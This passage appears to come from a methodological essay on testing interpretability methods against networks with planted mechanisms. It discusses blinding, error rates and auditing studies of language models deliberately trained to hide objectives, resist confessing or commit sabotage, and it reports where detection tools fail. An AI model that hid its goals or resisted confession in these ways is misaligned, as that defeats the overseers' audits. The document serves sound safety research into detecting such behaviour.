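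A second measurement could help more. Unlike a clock network's scores, a pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Suppose a check based on this and similar differences passes 95 percent of A networks and 20 percent of the others, and its errors are independent of the method's. If the method reports A and the network passes the check, the probability of A rises from 56 to 86 percent with equal priors, and from 39 to 75 percent with the other priors. The team can test whether the errors are independent by running both procedures on the same 300 networks.

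### Keeping the analysts blind

Most interpretability methods leave choices to the analyst, such as which prompts to use and when to stop looking. An analyst who knows that a network uses the clock algorithm may keep adjusting these choices until the clock algorithm appears, without meaning to cheat. The error rates would then describe how the method performs when the analyst knows the answer, which nobody will know for the target. One person should therefore build the networks, label them at random and keep the key secret until the analysts have submitted a report on every network.

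*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) describes a blind test of this kind on models of quick decisions. Twenty students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The experimenters varied how many dots moved together, whether the students should aim for speed or accuracy, and whether one direction was more common. They used the recorded responses to make 14 data sets, each with two conditions. Each set had a different combination of these three factors varying between its conditions, including one set where none of them varied.

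Seventeen teams analysed all 14 data sets without knowing what the experimenters had changed. For each set, they judged whether and in which direction the conditions differed in four quantities: the ease of the task, the students' caution, their bias towards one answer, and the time they spent on anything other than deciding. Each team therefore made 56 judgments.

Each of the 17 teams used a different procedure. Their accuracy averaged 71 percent and ranged from 62 to 84 percent. A team that always answered "no difference" would have been right 52 percent of the time, which makes the average less impressive.

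| Approach | Teams | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 5 | 74% |
| Full diffusion model, with extra variability from trial to trial | 5 | 73% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | 5 | 66% |
| Summary statistics, with no fitted model | 2 | 74% |

Simpler methods did about as well as complicated ones. The most accurate team used EZ2, which uses formulas to calculate the simple diffusion model's parameters from means and variances. But every data set had only two conditions, and Dutilh and colleagues expect complicated methods to do better in complicated experiments.

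The right answers were open to dispute because the experimenters knew what they had changed in the task but not what had changed in the students. People told to be accurate may also take longer to press the button. If the instruction affects both caution and this extra time, the simple diffusion model's score rises to 83 percent and the accumulator's falls to 56. Making one direction more common had no clear effect when students were aiming for accuracy, so in three data sets teams probably lost marks for missing a bias that was not there. Researchers who plant mechanisms in networks can avoid this problem by checking each network before handing it out.

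Blinding can make an analysis less accurate, because an analyst who knows how an experiment was set up can rule out absurd conclusions. Some of the blind teams got the direction of an effect backwards. Dutilh and colleagues expect unblinded analyses to be more accurate but also more biased.

### Searching for planted behaviours in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic held a blind exercise with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but all four teams studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would find other objectives. The teams also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

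Automated analysts can start each test afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. AuditBench is larger, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by two methods, training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They paired each method with two kinds of training against confessing, one weaker and one stronger.

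An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Averaged over the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The rate was 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training.

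How the behaviours were planted also changed which tools seemed useful. On the easiest models, tools that examine the network's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Researchers who tested only the easiest models would therefore have recommended tools that reduce success on the harder ones. These figures may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the models and included the same behaviours in their results.

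A test also needs networks with nothing planted in them, or an analyst who always reports a problem will get a perfect score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to commit sabotage and flagged neither of the two benign controls. Two controls are too few to measure the false alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

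All these exercises planted behaviours. The analysts had to say what a model tends to do, and nobody scored whether they had found the mechanism behind it. The exercises are good evidence of how much it matters how a behaviour is planted, but only indirect evidence about methods that claim to find circuits or features.

### From planted mechanisms to real networks

A team that trusts a method on a real network because it succeeded on planted mechanisms relies on five premises:

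1. In the recovery study, the method usually reported the planted mechanism, and seldom reported it when the network used a rival.
2. The test networks really used the mechanisms that the researchers meant to plant.
3. The target uses one of the mechanisms in the study.
4. The target resembles the test networks in everything that affects the method's errors.
5. The team applies the method to the target as it did in the study.

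If all five are true, a report about the target is about as reliable as the study's error rates and the prior probabilities imply. The study measures the method's errors directly, and the team can check the planting and keep the procedure fixed. But nobody can directly check whether the target's mechanism is on the list or whether the target resembles the test networks, because that would require knowing how the target works.

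### Planted mechanisms may be unlike learned ones

There is strong evidence that the way a behavior is planted in a model affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation concerned the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed it about equally often. The methods they tested included the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

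The oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained fresh models of a different type on these models' answers. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracles identified the quirks only 16.3 percent of the time. The rate was only 10.8 percent for models that had picked up a quirk from altered examples in their normal training data, which is probably closest to how a real model would acquire one. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

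This suggests planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find, but planting can also make them harder to find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando networks with a gentler method because the original training had damaged their ability to converse. The logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they make most likely, improved most on the networks whose general abilities had recovered most. A test on damaged networks may therefore underestimate how well a method works.

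Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts the language model Gemma 3 misread what a piece of code would do, but after they renamed two variables it did so in only 1 of 30. They had an AI agent predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words had all helped find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions.

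This result is worrying for anyone who relies on planted tests, but it does not isolate the effect of planting, because the task also changed. An agent looking for a hidden quirk can benefit from any hint about its topic. Here the agent could already see the behaviour and the proposed edit, and needed to know whether the edit would change the behaviour. The descriptions in words stated a connection between the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

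The best reply to the objection is to vary the planting procedure as part of the experiment. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on networks built in many ways, including networks taught by other networks. If a method's error rates stay similar across all of them, the team can more reasonably expect similar rates on the target. If the rates vary as much as the activation oracles' did, the team should report the whole range rather than rely on the average.

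Researchers can also include networks that learned their mechanism through ordinary training and have since been explained in detail, such as those trained on modular addition. These networks are more likely to be realistic than ones with planted mechanisms, but it is less certain that their accepted explanations are right. If a method succeeds on both kinds, its success is less likely to depend on an unrealistic network or a wrong explanation. Including trained networks only partly answers the objection about realism, because the networks that people have managed to explain are probably among the easier ones.

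### The true mechanism may not be on the list

Suppose the networks in the invented example might also use a fourth mechanism, D, and the method reports A for half of the networks that use D. If all four mechanisms are equally likely, the chance that a report of A is right falls from 56 to 43 percent. The team would not know about the drop if it had never thought of D.

A method should therefore be able to return "none of these", and the team should test whether it does so when none of its options is correct. One way is to leave out each known mechanism in turn. For example, the team removes C from the method's options, runs the method on the C networks, and counts how often it wrongly returns A or B. This estimates how the method behaves on a new mechanism.

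The estimate is still a guess about real networks, because a mechanism that nobody has thought of may differ from A, B and C more than they differ from one another. This is a bigger problem for a claim that the target uses A than for a comparative claim, such as that the evidence favours A over B, which can be correct even if the target uses neither.

### Realistic test networks are costly

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model from scratch for each rival mechanism. Most studies alter small existing models instead, which takes much less compute but leaves open whether the results hold for large ones.

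Some kinds of realism cost little. In the experiments of Szablewski and colleagues, some of the teachers had learned their quirk after normal training, from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The oracles identified the quirk in only 6.0 percent of attempts on the models these teachers trained. Those models were therefore at least as hard a test as the ones that had learned from altered training data, and they took far less computation. Wang and colleagues repair damage by mixing a network's new weights with its old ones:

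W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The planted behaviour is gone at q = 0 and at full strength at q = 1. Researchers can try many values in between without further training and choose one that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the network's general abilities.

A team can also test in stages, starting with small networks, where it can afford hundreds of copies, and building expensive networks only for methods that do well. This saves the most money if failure on the small networks is a good reason to drop a method.

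### Why failure counts for more than success

A method that works on real networks should nearly always pass an easy test, but one that fails on real networks may pass too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that methods that work on real networks pass the test 95 percent of the time, that other methods pass it 60 percent of the time, and that a given method is equally likely to be either kind. A pass then raises the probability that the method works on real networks from 50 to 61 percent, while a failure lowers it to 11 percent. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that methods that struggle in a setting as favourable as Pando are unlikely to solve harder problems, but that success on Pando doesn't guarantee success on those problems.

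The argument assumes that the planted case is easy for the method, which is not always true. The very small gradients of the InterpBench networks may have worsened the results of edge attribution patching, and the logit lens did worse on networks that training had damaged. Before rejecting a method, a team should check that another method can find the mechanism in the same networks, and that the first method still fails when the team plants the mechanism differently.

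Pando passes the first of these checks. Gradients distinguished the facts a rule used from those it did not, with an AUROC above 0.79, while the signals from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. The information was therefore in the networks, but the autoencoders missed it. However, Google had trained these autoencoders on the original Gemma 2, before Zhong and colleagues added the rules, so the autoencoders may have had no directions for what the rules introduced. The failure is stronger evidence against using ready-made autoencoders on altered networks than against autoencoders in general.

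A successful recovery should also be claimed only for the conditions tested. With relevance patching, the agent identified the relevant facts with an F1 of 98.6 percent when a rule used one fact, but only 56.7 percent when it used four. Researchers who had tested only one-fact rules might have expected similar results with four.
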